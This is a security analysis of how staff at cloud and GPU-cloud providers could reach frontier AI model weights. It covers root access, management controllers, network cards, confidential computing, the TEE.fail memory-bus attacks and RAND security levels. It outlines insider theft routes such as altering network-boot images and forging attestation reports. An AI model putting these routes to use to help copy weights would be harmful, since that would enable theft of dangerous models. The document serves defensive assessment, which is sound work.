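These results may not apply to the largest training clusters, which a provider may build for a single developer under a private contract. Such a cluster could do better on some tests because its machines, and perhaps its network, would be dedicated to that developer. A developer spending billions of dollars could also negotiate over which of the provider's staff may log in and who approves them.

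A cluster that uses the latest accelerators might need more staff access than an established service, because engineers often have to debug new hardware directly. It may also lack some standard protections. Google encrypts traffic between workloads on its infrastructure but exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside the data center's physical security. This exemption seems likely to cover large AI clusters, and anyone who could tap their links might then be able to read weights as they move between machines.

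Google also places some of its servers in other companies' data centers, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks. If a developer's cluster is in one of these buildings, the access that the other company's staff may have is also a consideration.

A developer could ask the provider to remove emergency exceptions from the contract, though this would slow repairs. Google already does something similar for customers who buy its Sovereign Controls packages. It turns off automatic approval for them, so its staff cannot access their data during an outage until they agree.

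## GPU clouds whose staff keep root access

Frontier developers rent from GPU clouds as well as from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the GPU clouds' current customers. All three authors write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and rates GPU clouds.

CoreWeave has published the most about its arrangements with frontier developers. CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI would train its most advanced models on CoreWeave's cloud, under contracts totaling about $22.4 billion. In April 2026, Anthropic signed a multiyear deal to build and deploy its Claude models on CoreWeave's machines, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

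Staff at CoreWeave and some of its competitors can get root access to servers that customers rent. Whether a frontier developer has to accept this depends mostly on what it rents and the terms it negotiates.

### Why staff have root

AWS does not need staff logins because it designed its own cards and firmware to manage each host from outside. GPU clouds generally use standard servers and NVIDIA's designs, and some leave out the hypervisor. CoreWeave, for example, runs the orchestration software Kubernetes directly on physical servers. The customer's workload then runs on the same operating system that CoreWeave's engineers have to patch and debug, and much of that work requires root.

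NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers GPU clouds that partner with NVIDIA, makes the operator responsible for everything from the building to the host operating system and orchestration software. The customer manages only its applications, which run in containers (packaged programs that share the host's operating system). The operator's technicians also need physical access to replace failed accelerators.

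An engineer can have the equivalent of root without logging in to a server. Someone with full control of a Kubernetes cluster can normally start a container with unrestricted privileges on any machine in the cluster and read that machine's memory from inside the container. A developer that asks a provider who can log in should also ask who can administer the cluster.

### Managed clusters

In a managed cluster, the provider installs and updates the operating system, and the customer submits jobs. CoreWeave maintains the operating system image, the drivers and the Kubernetes control plane, which assigns jobs to machines. If a customer changes a component that CoreWeave manages, CoreWeave's automation reverts the change. Staff with root in such a cluster can read the weights in host memory, decrypted weight files, and any keys that the orchestration software gives to jobs.

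Other companies' software may have similar access. CoreWeave's Kubernetes clusters include the security product CrowdStrike by default. Such products usually need high privileges on each machine to look for intruders. At SL3, RAND wants no third-party service to have access to the weights, so a developer aiming for that level would probably have to get CoreWeave to remove CrowdStrike or restrict what it can read.

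On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the unnamed provider confirmed that its own infrastructure key opened every machine without a password. Anyone with a copy of that key had root on the whole cluster.

### Bare metal

A developer that rents bare-metal servers gets root access and can delete the provider's accounts. The provider usually still controls the baseboard management controller and the firmware, and sometimes also controls the boot image, the copy of the operating system that a server loads when it starts.

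An engineer with access to the management controller can open the server's console, but the developer's operating system will require a password. To get around this, the engineer can restart the machine from a different operating system and alter the software on its disk. The restart clears the weights from memory, and the developer can see that the machine has gone offline, but restarts are common in a cluster of thousands of machines. When the server comes back online, the developer's orchestration software may load the weights onto it again, and the altered software can copy them.

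Network booting makes it easier for a cloud engineer to tamper with servers. If servers fetch their operating system over the network every time they start, an engineer who controls the operating system image can change that one file instead of tampering with each machine. Altered firmware is harder to produce, but it survives when the developer reinstalls the operating system.

Developers can close some of these routes by using their own keys to check the software at startup and by taking over the management controllers. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters and generally leave the provider with read-only access to its own systems. These terms are much better than those ordinary customers get. But read access is enough to steal the weights, so this arrangement is safe only if the provider can read data such as temperatures and error counts, and not memory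 or files.

### The computer on the network card

Many GPU clouds put an NVIDIA BlueField card in each server. BlueField is a network card with its own processor, memory and Linux operating system. On CoreWeave's servers, the cards handle network booting and firewalls and keep customers' networks apart.

This resembles AWS's Nitro Cards, but BlueField is mainly meant to protect the provider and other customers from whoever controls the server, and it does little to protect the customer using that server from the provider. AWS combined its cards with a host that staff cannot log in to, whereas CoreWeave's engineers can still get a login on the server. CoreWeave's description of the cards also does not mention any limits on the staff who run them.

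Staff who control the card can inspect or redirect the traffic that passes through it, which may include weights being loaded from storage. They could also make the server boot an altered image. Like other devices on a server's internal links, the card may be able to read host memory directly unless the server's settings prevent it. Traffic between accelerators normally uses a separate network, which the provider usually runs too.

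NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode for these cards, which treats the server, and therefore the customer, as untrusted and stops someone with root on the server from reaching the card. In the default mode, the card trusts the server's administrator. Nanos and colleagues found at least one rented machine on which a customer could have reached the card. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not clean the card, so a previous customer or a dishonest employee could leave altered software on it for the next customer.

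### How CoreWeave's engineers get in

CoreWeave's employees have no standing access to customers' environments, according to CoreWeave's *Support Access Management*. An engineer who needs access requests it from a monitored company device and gives a reason. The engineer can request access to the Kubernetes cluster or to the physical servers underneath it. For the cluster, CoreWeave lists a read-only role without access to stored passwords and keys, and a role with full control. On a server, the engineer typically logs in as a user who can run commands as root. Access lasts eight hours by default.

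The developer can approve these requests only if it has asked CoreWeave to turn on that feature. Otherwise, CoreWeave presumably approves them itself, and it does not say how many people have to agree.

With the feature on, a request expires if the developer does not respond within two hours. CoreWeave describes no exception for emergencies, which makes the rule stricter than Microsoft's Customer Lockbox. If the approval system fails, CoreWeave asks for written permission by Slack or email. Time spent waiting for approval does not count as downtime under CoreWeave's service commitments, so a developer with a broken cluster has a strong incentive to approve quickly.

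CoreWeave records the commands that engineers run and provides the record within 24 hours of a request. Copying the weights could take only minutes, so the record would probably come too late to stop a theft.

The feature also covers only the cluster and the servers. CoreWeave does not list the management controllers, the network cards or the systems that build its operating system images. A customer can choose among published images and decide when machines restart with a new one, but CoreWeave builds the images. An engineer who put malicious code into an image might reach the weights without sending the developer a request.

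### What the contracts add

CoreWeave has filed two of its customer contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. The agreement prohibits CoreWeave from accessing OpenAI's data except to comply with the law or a binding official demand, and CoreWeave must notify OpenAI in writing beforehand. The definition of data includes any files stored in OpenAI's environment, so the ban should cover model weights.

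CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, is looser. CoreWeave may access Meta's data "as necessary to provide the Services," but must bind everyone with access to confidentiality. The difference makes sense if CoreWeave expected to manage more of the software for Meta. It also suggests that a bare-metal customer can negotiate much tighter terms.

OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses if it shares the results with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to use outside subcontractors for any core part of the service. OpenAI can also request stricter security than the contract requires as a new feature, which CoreWeave must provide at cost plus a margin unless that is impracticable. OpenAI could perhaps use this clause to request a two-person rule for the server room.

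The filed contracts leave out the exhibits that set the detailed security standards, so outsiders cannot tell how CoreWeave screens the staff who work on these clusters, or whether any technical control enforces the ban on access. Under the general policy in CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance*, employees sign confidentiality agreements and access customer data only when critical operations require it, which implies that staff are able to reach the data.

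### Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius

Lambda is unusually clear about who can log in. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes three levels of service on clusters that it dedicates to one customer:

- **Self-managed:** Lambda keeps no standing remote access, though the customer can grant it temporarily.
- **Co-managed:** Lambda keeps limited access, which the customer can revoke at any time.
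- **Fully managed:** only Lambda can administer the servers, and the customer cannot log in to them directly.

The same hardware could therefore pass or fail the first of the seven tests depending on which level of support the developer buys.

Lambda describes separate machines that its staff use to monitor and support the cluster, and a management network that reaches the servers' management controllers and network cards. It does not say whether staff still know the controllers' passwords after they hand over a self-managed cluster. A careful developer would change those passwords and take control of the firewall in front of the management network.

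Lambda encrypts stored data, but by default it does not encrypt traffic between the storage and the servers. Unless the developer has added its own encryption, someone who has tapped the cable between them could copy a service's weights as they load at startup. Lambda relies on building access controls to prevent this, but these do not protect against people who are allowed in.

Crusoe manages the hypervisor or bare-metal setup, the Kubernetes control plane and the base operating system images, according to its *Shared Responsibility Model*. Its support engineers cannot enter a customer's Kubernetes cluster until the customer turns on access, according to *Support Access*. The customer can then see who has access and why.

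Crusoe also says that support staff have no permission to read secrets or data inside the customer's containers. But one of the two support roles can run diagnostic commands, and Crusoe warns that a support visit may leave "node-shell" containers running. Tools with that name usually open a root command line on the server. If Crusoe's version does too, its engineers may be able to read much more than their permissions allow.

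Revoking access can also be slow. If the customer switches it off with the normal command, engineers can keep using existing certificates until they expire, because Kubernetes cannot cancel a certificate. In the example Crusoe gives, a request stays valid for 28 hours. To cut off access at once, the customer has to delete the support roles. These controls apply to the cluster, and Crusoe's description of them does not cover which of its staff can log in to the physical hosts.

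Each customer's managed Kubernetes cluster runs in its own virtual machines, according to Nebius' *Security you can rely on*, so Nebius runs a layer of software underneath the customer's system. Its security overview does not cover staff logins to that layer, so staff access to hosts is unknown at Nebius too.

Nebius' *Data Processing Agreement* binds staff to confidentiality and lets a customer send an independent auditor once a year. But the agreement protects personal data, which would not normally include model weights, so a developer would need similar terms in its main contract. According to an older Nebius page, the company checks the background of every job candidate and reviews staff permissions every six months. RAND also suggests a six-month interval, but for screening the people with access rather than reviewing their permissions.

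### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

GPU clouds often cite two kinds of audit as evidence of good security. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent auditor checks a company's controls against a set of criteria. Crusoe explains that a Type I examination assesses how the controls are designed at one point in time, while Type II assesses how well they work over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security risks. Crusoe has SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. CoreWeave has SOC 2 Type II for bare metal and managed Kubernetes, and Lambda has it for security and availability.

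Suppose a provider requires a manager to approve each grant of root access and to review the list of people who have it every three months. A SOC 2 auditor would check a sample of the grants for approvals and look for records of the reviews. If the records were complete, the provider could pass with 200 engineers on the list. The auditor would not normally ask whether those engineers need root, or whether the provider could redesign its hosts to do without it. The audit also would not reveal that an engineer had used approved root access to copy weights, unless the provider's own monitoring had detected the copying.

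The audits give some protection against insiders by making it more likely that a provider removes the accounts of people who leave, keeps logs and knows who has access. The full SOC 2 report is also useful to a developer because it describes the controls and any failures the auditor found. CoreWeave's *Trust Center* offers audit reports to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A developer reading one should check whether it covers the management controllers and the company that owns the building.

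GPU clouds often rent space in other companies' data centers, where both the cloud's staff and the landlord's staff may be able to physically reach the developer's machines. CoreWeave requires its landlords to follow the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 frameworks, and Lambda reviews its landlords' SOC 2 reports.

### What ClusterMAX measures

SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds in a series called ClusterMAX. It reviewed 84 providers in ten categories, including security, for version 2.0 in November 2025. Some of the lowest-ranked companies in the first edition had neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

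CoreWeave is the only provider rated Platinum, the top rating in SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* lists the company's security strengths as isolating customers from one another, testing its own defenses, detecting threats and complying with standards. None of these limits what CoreWeave's own engineers can access, so a provider can evidently earn the highest rating while its staff can get root on request.

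For version 3.0, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Most of the bad designs that Nanos and colleagues describe would let one customer reach another, but one would let the provider's own employees get privileged access to a customer's logs and dashboards without the customer's permission.

The results were poor at some providers. One had given SemiAnalysis a monitoring dashboard whose underlying key gave access to every customer's logs and measurements, including those of AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. At another, old software and weak network rules let the testers run code in a second customer account that the provider had set up for them. On a third provider's network, they could see 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. The providers have since fixed the flaws or confirmed in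 writing that they are doing so.

A dishonest employee could use the same flaws. A junior support worker with no root access to any machine might use a monitoring key with excessive permissions to find the machines that serve a valuable model, then attack them as an outside customer could. But Nanos and colleagues tested clusters that ordinary customers can rent, so their results may be weak evidence about a private cluster that a frontier developer has designed with its provider.

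### The advantage of a dedicated site

GPU clouds can do better than a standard AWS, Google or Microsoft region on the third of the seven tests, dedicated equipment. Those regions fail it because customers share the network.

Lambda's private clusters share no components with other customers from the outer firewall inward. On its cheaper on-demand clusters, customers share an Ethernet network that Lambda's *Security posture* describes as logically isolated. Private-cluster customers can order a locked cage, a room with solid walls from floor to ceiling, or a whole data hall. They can control the badge readers, install cameras and post their own guards.

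These options match RAND's measures quite closely. At SL3, RAND calls for the developer or a high-end security service to guard the premises, and the developer can do so here. A developer that controls the door can also refuse to let any technician in alone. For SL4, the walled room is a better choice than the cage, because SL4 requires at least a separate room and an ordinary mesh cage may not block the signals that machines give off.

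A dedicated site could also make an output limit practical. Lambda lets customers install their own network equipment, so a developer could put a device at the edge of the cluster that restricts how much data leaves. The limit would have to cover the management connections too. Lambda has a separate backup link for emergencies, which it describes as low-bandwidth, but it doesn't give a speed. At 10 megabits per second, someone could send 1 terabyte in about nine days, or a 4-bit copy of the weights in a little over two. Lambda uses a firewall to block general traffic on this link, but RAND calls for hardware limits at SL4.

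Dedicated sites also have a disadvantage. Everyone who works at a site with one customer knows whose machines they are, and so does anyone trying to recruit an insider there. In a large shared region, a technician may not know which of thousands of racks holds a frontier model.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also build dedicated sites, so this advantage is not unique to GPU clouds. But Lambda sells separation as a standard option, while a developer would probably have to negotiate for it with one of the larger companies.

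### How GPU clouds do on the seven tests

RAND has not scored any of these providers, and the results below are again an interpretation of what the providers have published. The results apply to ordinary servers without confidential computing. A range means the result depends on the provider or the contract.

| Test | Managed cluster, shared site | Bare metal, shared site | Bare metal, dedicated site |
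|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login and memory | Fail where staff can get root; otherwise not shown | Fail to probable pass | Fail to probable pass |
| 2. Host software | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 3. Dedicated equipment | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 4. Physical access | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown, or pass if the developer controls entry |
| 5. Encryption in use | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 6. Output limits | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the developer adds hardware |
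| 7. Vetting | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

CoreWeave's managed clusters fail the first test because its engineers can get root access with approval. The result for Crusoe and Nebius is "not shown" because their staff's access to hosts is unknown. With bare metal, the result depends largely on who can use the server's management controller. If the provider's staff can use it freely, they can get into the server by restarting it. If the developer controls it and the provider's staff have no other login, the host comes close to AWS's result on this test, but without the outside review that AWS commissioned.

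None of the four providers describes a rule requiring two people to approve every change to host software and firmware. They may well have one, since many software companies require a second reviewer. A bare-metal customer can require two approvals for operating system changes but still depends on the provider for some of the firmware.

A separate network card does not improve any of these results by itself. It keeps customers apart more reliably, but they still share the network, and the provider's staff control the card. It also adds firmware that someone could alter.

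Under the functional reading of RAND's third-party rule, a developer with bare metal at a dedicated site could plausibly meet SL3's provider-related requirements. It would need to control the management controllers and have evidence that the provider reviews firmware changes and screens its staff well. In its use of dedicated equipment, it would be ahead of a customer in a standard AWS region. Under the strict reading, it would still fail to meet the requirements because the provider could change the firmware beneath its system.

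A managed cluster on which staff can get root does not meet SL3 under either reading, even if the developer approves every session. Each engineer the developer lets in also counts toward RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights. CoreWeave does not say how many of its engineers can request root.

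## Confidential computing, which hides weights from the host

AWS prevents its staff from reading customers' memory by giving them no way to log in. With confidential computing, staff can still log in to the host, even as root, but the hardware stops them from reading what the customer is processing. A GPU cloud could therefore keep repairing its machines as usual without giving its engineers access to the weights.

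The hardware hides weights from the host by setting aside a protected area, or trusted execution environment. On a server processor, this is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The accelerators need protection too, because the model runs on them. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), and NVIDIA's later generations also support it.

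### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for running a model whose weights the cloud provider cannot read. Pattern Labs is an AI security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. On a server with NVIDIA accelerators, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the files in cloud storage.
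2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine from a software image that the developer has approved. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the image, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor and the accelerator each sign a report on their own state. The accelerator signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory and never exposes to software. A verification service compares both reports with known good values.
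4. The virtual machine sends this evidence to the developer's key service, along with a public key that it has just generated. If the evidence matches the approved software, the service uses the public key to encrypt the weights' key and sends it back. Only that virtual machine can open the reply.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator, and the accelerator decrypts them in its own memory.

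The weights are readable inside the accelerator and are safe there only because it blocks reads from outside and switches off its debugging features.

An engineer who dumped the host's memory would get encrypted data. If an engineer restarted a bare-metal server and altered its disk, as in the previous section, the fingerprint would no longer match and the key service would not release the key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that attestation usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

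### Who runs the key service

The whole arrangement depends on the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to put it.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key management system, which often supports attestation already. But the provider has physical and network access to that system, so it could in principle bypass the rules for releasing the key and decrypt the weights. A developer that uses the system therefore has to trust the provider, which confidential computing is meant to avoid. An outsider who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could also change the rules and give themselves the key.

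The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, perhaps in a different cloud. This removes the provider's access, but the developer has to build a secure key service, check attestation reports correctly and protect a connection that crosses the internet.

The last option is to run the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. This is difficult because some protected areas have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously with the key in encrypted memory, and a power cut could erase the key.

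Wherever the key service is, it has to stop accepting old software. If the developer finds a flaw in an approved image and forgets to withdraw the approval, an attacker can start the old image and use the flaw to get the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

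NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the people who should no longer be able to see weights or keys using their normal permissions, including support staff and anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data center. This covers nearly all the provider employees described as risks in earlier sections. The provider can still switch the machine off or refuse to start it, so the developer depends on the provider for availability.

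In exchange, the developer has to trust some new parties:

- **The chip makers.** NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD design the hardware, write its firmware and control the keys behind the attestation reports.
- **Whoever checks the reports.** NVIDIA runs a verification service for its accelerators. An administrator who corrupted the checks could approve a machine that should have failed.
- **Whoever builds the software image.** If the provider builds it, the developer can't be sure that it contains no hidden code for copying weights.

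Errors by chip makers are a concern. Google found a flaw in how AMD processors checked the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. The flaw, published in February 2025, let malicious microcode load on machines using SEV-SNP. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists it in a timeline that also includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying encrypted data.

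The developer can build the image itself. If it shares the work with the provider, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each compiles the same source code separately and checks that the results are identical. The provider may also supply software that runs inside the protected area. Hazy Research, a Stanford group that tested an H100 on Azure, cautioned that real security against the provider requires either virtual machine code that the customer can inspect or the customer's own virtualization software.

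For a developer worried about cloud staff, this is probably a good trade. Chip makers' employees have no routine access to the servers, and one who wanted to steal weights would usually need help from someone at the data center. But a flaw in a chip affects every cloud that uses it, whereas a dishonest engineer at a cloud provider endangers only that provider's customers.

### RAND's three conditions

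RAND asks for confidential computing at SL4, "when available," and sets three conditions for it. Current products from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD only partly meet those conditions.

| RAND's condition | Current products |
|---|---|
| The protected area resists physical attack | Not met. All three companies exclude physical attack |
| A key generated in the protected area, and stored only there, encrypts the weights | Possible, but the developer has to build it |
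| Only audited, signed code runs, and it outputs nothing but the model's response | Partly met. The hardware can check the code, but the developer has to audit it |

GPUs still lack the physical protection that RAND found missing in 2024, and NVIDIA's threat model also leaves out side channels.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording of the second condition effectively requires the key service to be inside the protected area. Most of the simpler setups, in which an outside service sends the key to the server, would therefore not meet SL4. Read literally, the condition also prevents two servers from sharing a key, so a service with hundreds of servers might need a separately encrypted copy of the weights for each one.

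Attestation helps with the third condition by proving that the approved code is running, but it can't show that the code is safe. A bug in the program that reads users' requests could let an attacker take over the protected area from outside. Frontier models run on large software packages with many dependencies, and RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict security review.

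Thiergart and colleagues warn in the draft SL5 standard that an attacker might get data out of an accelerator by combining operations that are each harmless. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft suggests bundling operations into larger units and verifying that no unit, alone or combined with others, can leak the weights. This would not need the chip maker's cooperation, though it might make the software more complicated.

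### Blackwell's dependence on the host processor

Thiergart and colleagues also criticize NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators for relying on the protected area in the host processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. They want the accelerator to do both itself, so that it stays secure even if the processor is compromised.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis of NVIDIA's system, supports this criticism. In a typical setup, the confidential virtual machine on the processor holds all the sensitive code and data before sending them to the GPU, and it fully controls the GPU's configuration. Someone who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore get the weights without attacking the GPU.

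The alternative is feasible, at least in research. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the host processor is not trusted. Encrypted weights could then pass through the host without being decrypted there. But new hardware features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach chip makers while a chip's architecture can still change.

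Accelerators without built-in support for confidential computing have weaker protection. The provider can connect one to a protected area on the main processor, but data then travels between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure. A developer that rents less common chips should ask which kind of protection they have.

### Speed and the number of linked accelerators

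Performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing for running models. NVIDIA tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on a server with its B300 accelerators and found that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. The average loss was about 5 percent for short inputs and 3 percent for long ones. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, which is near the top of the 92.5 to 99 percent range it measured.

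Most of the delay comes from encrypting each piece of work that the processor sends to the accelerator. Larger pieces take more computation, so encryption adds a smaller percentage to the total time. This is consistent with Hazy Research's result on an H100, where a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs took less than 1 percent longer to respond. A service that uses 10,000 accelerators would have to rent about 500 more to make up for a 5 percent loss. That is expensive, but a developer might well accept it to protect a model that cost far more to train.

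These tests don't cover training. Reinforcement learning constantly moves new weights between machines, and NVIDIA warns that encryption reduces the bandwidth between processor and accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also limit their design to running finished models. If a model is trained on ordinary servers, they hold readable copies of its weights before it is deployed, and the developer has to protect or destroy those copies.

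Another limit has been the number of accelerators that can share one protected area. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems support up to eight and encrypt the NVLink connections between them. Eight B300s together have about 2 terabytes of memory, enough for a 1-terabyte model, but a large service may spread a model over many more chips.

NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a full rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and that it is the first system to offer confidential computing at that scale. Developers also need to verify all these parts together. According to the program for an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. If even one switch went unchecked, someone might use it to reach the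 weights.

### Cheap physical attacks

In late 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeated the memory protection in Intel and AMD server processors. Each used inexpensive hardware attached to the server's memory.

The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and a European team developed Battering RAM. The module used for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the hardware for the two attacks at between $50 and $1,000.

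*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by the WireTap researchers, extended the threat to current servers with DDR5 memory. It reports that hobbyists could carry out the attack for under $1,000 with secondhand parts. Earlier work had estimated that this kind of equipment cost about $170,000.

The researchers extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. Intel's system still rated the machines as fully trusted. With those keys, the researchers could forge a report for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer as their own, and they extracted cryptographic keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

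Chuang and colleagues attacked the host processor's memory, not the accelerator's, and did not steal a frontier model. But the processor handles the key to the weights before the accelerator receives anything, so a thief would not need to attack the accelerator.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. The weakness is in the part of the processor that encrypts memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing it requires changes to the hardware.

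TEE Anchor also points out that these attacks require installing a device on the machine, so servers in well-guarded data centers are harder to attack. Guarding the building protects against burglars much more than against technicians, who are allowed to open servers and whose job includes replacing memory modules.

The attacker also needs control of the host's software. TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system kernel, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). At a cloud whose engineers have root, some staff already have that control. A provider that keeps people with root out of the server room, and gives its technicians no logins, would force at least two people to cooperate on the attack. Microsoft already separates these roles.

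Guarding the building doesn't prevent forged reports, because someone who takes a signing key from one processor can use it to sign reports about software on any machine, including one outside the data center. A key service that accepts every validly signed report could release the key that decrypts the weights to a thief's computer. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors that the user knows are in secure places. A frontier developer could keep such a list for its own cluster fairly easily, since it knows which servers it rents. But it would depend on the provider to say where they are unless its own staff recorded the processors during installation.

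### Whether frontier developers use it

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it runs its main production models under confidential computing. Anthropic has probably published the most on the subject, but its paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and risks and doesn't describe a working service. Irregular describes the work as a research collaboration. The paper shows that Anthropic considered the cloud provider a possible threat to its weights, since the design assumes that the attacker may control everything outside the protected area.

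In *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a writer on the forum LessWrong thinks Anthropic is likely building such a system and predicts, with about 70 percent confidence, that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027. The main selling point would be user privacy, but the same protected area could also hold the weights.

Cohere, a smaller developer that sells models to businesses, already offers a product of this kind called Model Vault Encrypted. It runs models in confidential virtual machines whose memory the cloud operator cannot read, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's *Security Model* says the product aims to keep customers' prompts and the model's responses hidden from everyone else involved, including Cohere. The product's existence suggests the technology is ready for commercial use, though not necessarily at the scale of the largest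 AI services.

Experts still consider most of the work unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing for weights and other key components came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, similar to the one RAND wants at SL5, came eighth.

### Checking a proof or trusting a design

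When a provider removes operator access, the customer has to trust the provider's account of its own hosts. AWS backs its account with a contract and an outside review, but a developer that rents a Nitro server can't test whether a hidden login exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find such restrictions hard to verify, but say that a third party verified Nitro's. This overstates NCC Group's review, which covered only the design.

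With confidential computing, the developer can check evidence from a server every time it starts. If the provider changes the software around the weights, the developer finds out before releasing the key. The provider's hypervisor also can't reach the weights, so what it does matters little. This is a substantial advantage over Nitro, whose main remaining software risk is a malicious update.

The evidence is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, and after TEE.fail a valid signature no longer proves that the protection is real. The developer still has to trust a design, but it is the chip maker's rather than the cloud provider's. Independent researchers can buy the chip and try to break it, whereas nobody outside AWS can buy a Nitro host to take apart.

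Each approach covers a weakness in the other. TEE.fail requires control of the host's software, which a technician would not have on a host with no staff login. If somebody did alter that software, confidential computing would protect the weights.

### Two clouds on the seven tests

The table compares two clouds. The first is a GPU cloud that offers confidential computing but whose staff keep root access. The second is a cloud like AWS, where staff have no shell access and confidential computing is not used for the weights. Both are standard shared sites, and the developer runs its own key service. The results are an interpretation of published designs, not RAND's scores.

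| Test | Staff root, with confidential computing | No staff login, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login and memory | Probable pass: staff can log in but cannot read the weights | Pass |
| 2. Host software | Probable pass: altered host software cannot read the weights | Probable pass: changes need review and signing |
| 3. Dedicated equipment | Fail | Fail |
| 4. Physical access | Not shown | Not shown |
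| 5. Encryption in use | Partial: stops remote staff but not a physical attack | Fail |
| 6. Output limits | Fail | Fail |
| 7. Vetting | Not shown | Not shown |

The first result is debatable because the test requires that staff be unable to log in, and this cloud's staff can. The cloud passes because the hardware stops them from reading the weights. For the same reason, engineers with root access would no longer count toward RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights.

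Confidential computing therefore makes the most difference at GPU clouds. Under the functional reading of RAND's third-party rule, a managed cluster that used it could plausibly meet SL3's provider-related requirements even if staff could get root, provided that the cluster also had a dedicated network and well-screened staff. But some GPU clouds would have to change how they work. CoreWeave, for example, runs Kubernetes directly on physical servers, whereas NVIDIA's design needs a confidential virtual machine.

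A developer that relies on confidential computing should be concerned about physical access at SL3 as well as SL4. The equipment for the attack costs under $1,000, which the OC3 attackers that SL3 is meant to stop can afford. An engineer who has root and can also enter the server room alone would have everything the attack requires. Under the strict reading, neither cloud passes SL3.

Neither cloud reaches SL4. Confidential computing brings a provider closer to the SL4 encryption requirements, but it does not limit output. An attacker who used a bug to take control inside the protected area could still send the weights out over the same fast network.

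## Whether developers' commitments cover cloud staff

Every design described so far leaves some provider staff with a possible route to the weights. RAND's levels are not binding, so whether a developer has to close that route depends largely on what it has promised. Anthropic is the most useful case because it has published detailed security commitments, it offers its Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and its staff have argued in public about whether the commitments cover those companies' employees.

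### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could not rule out that the model needed them, because newer models were getting closer to being able to help people with basic scientific training obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's ASL levels do not match RAND's SL levels.

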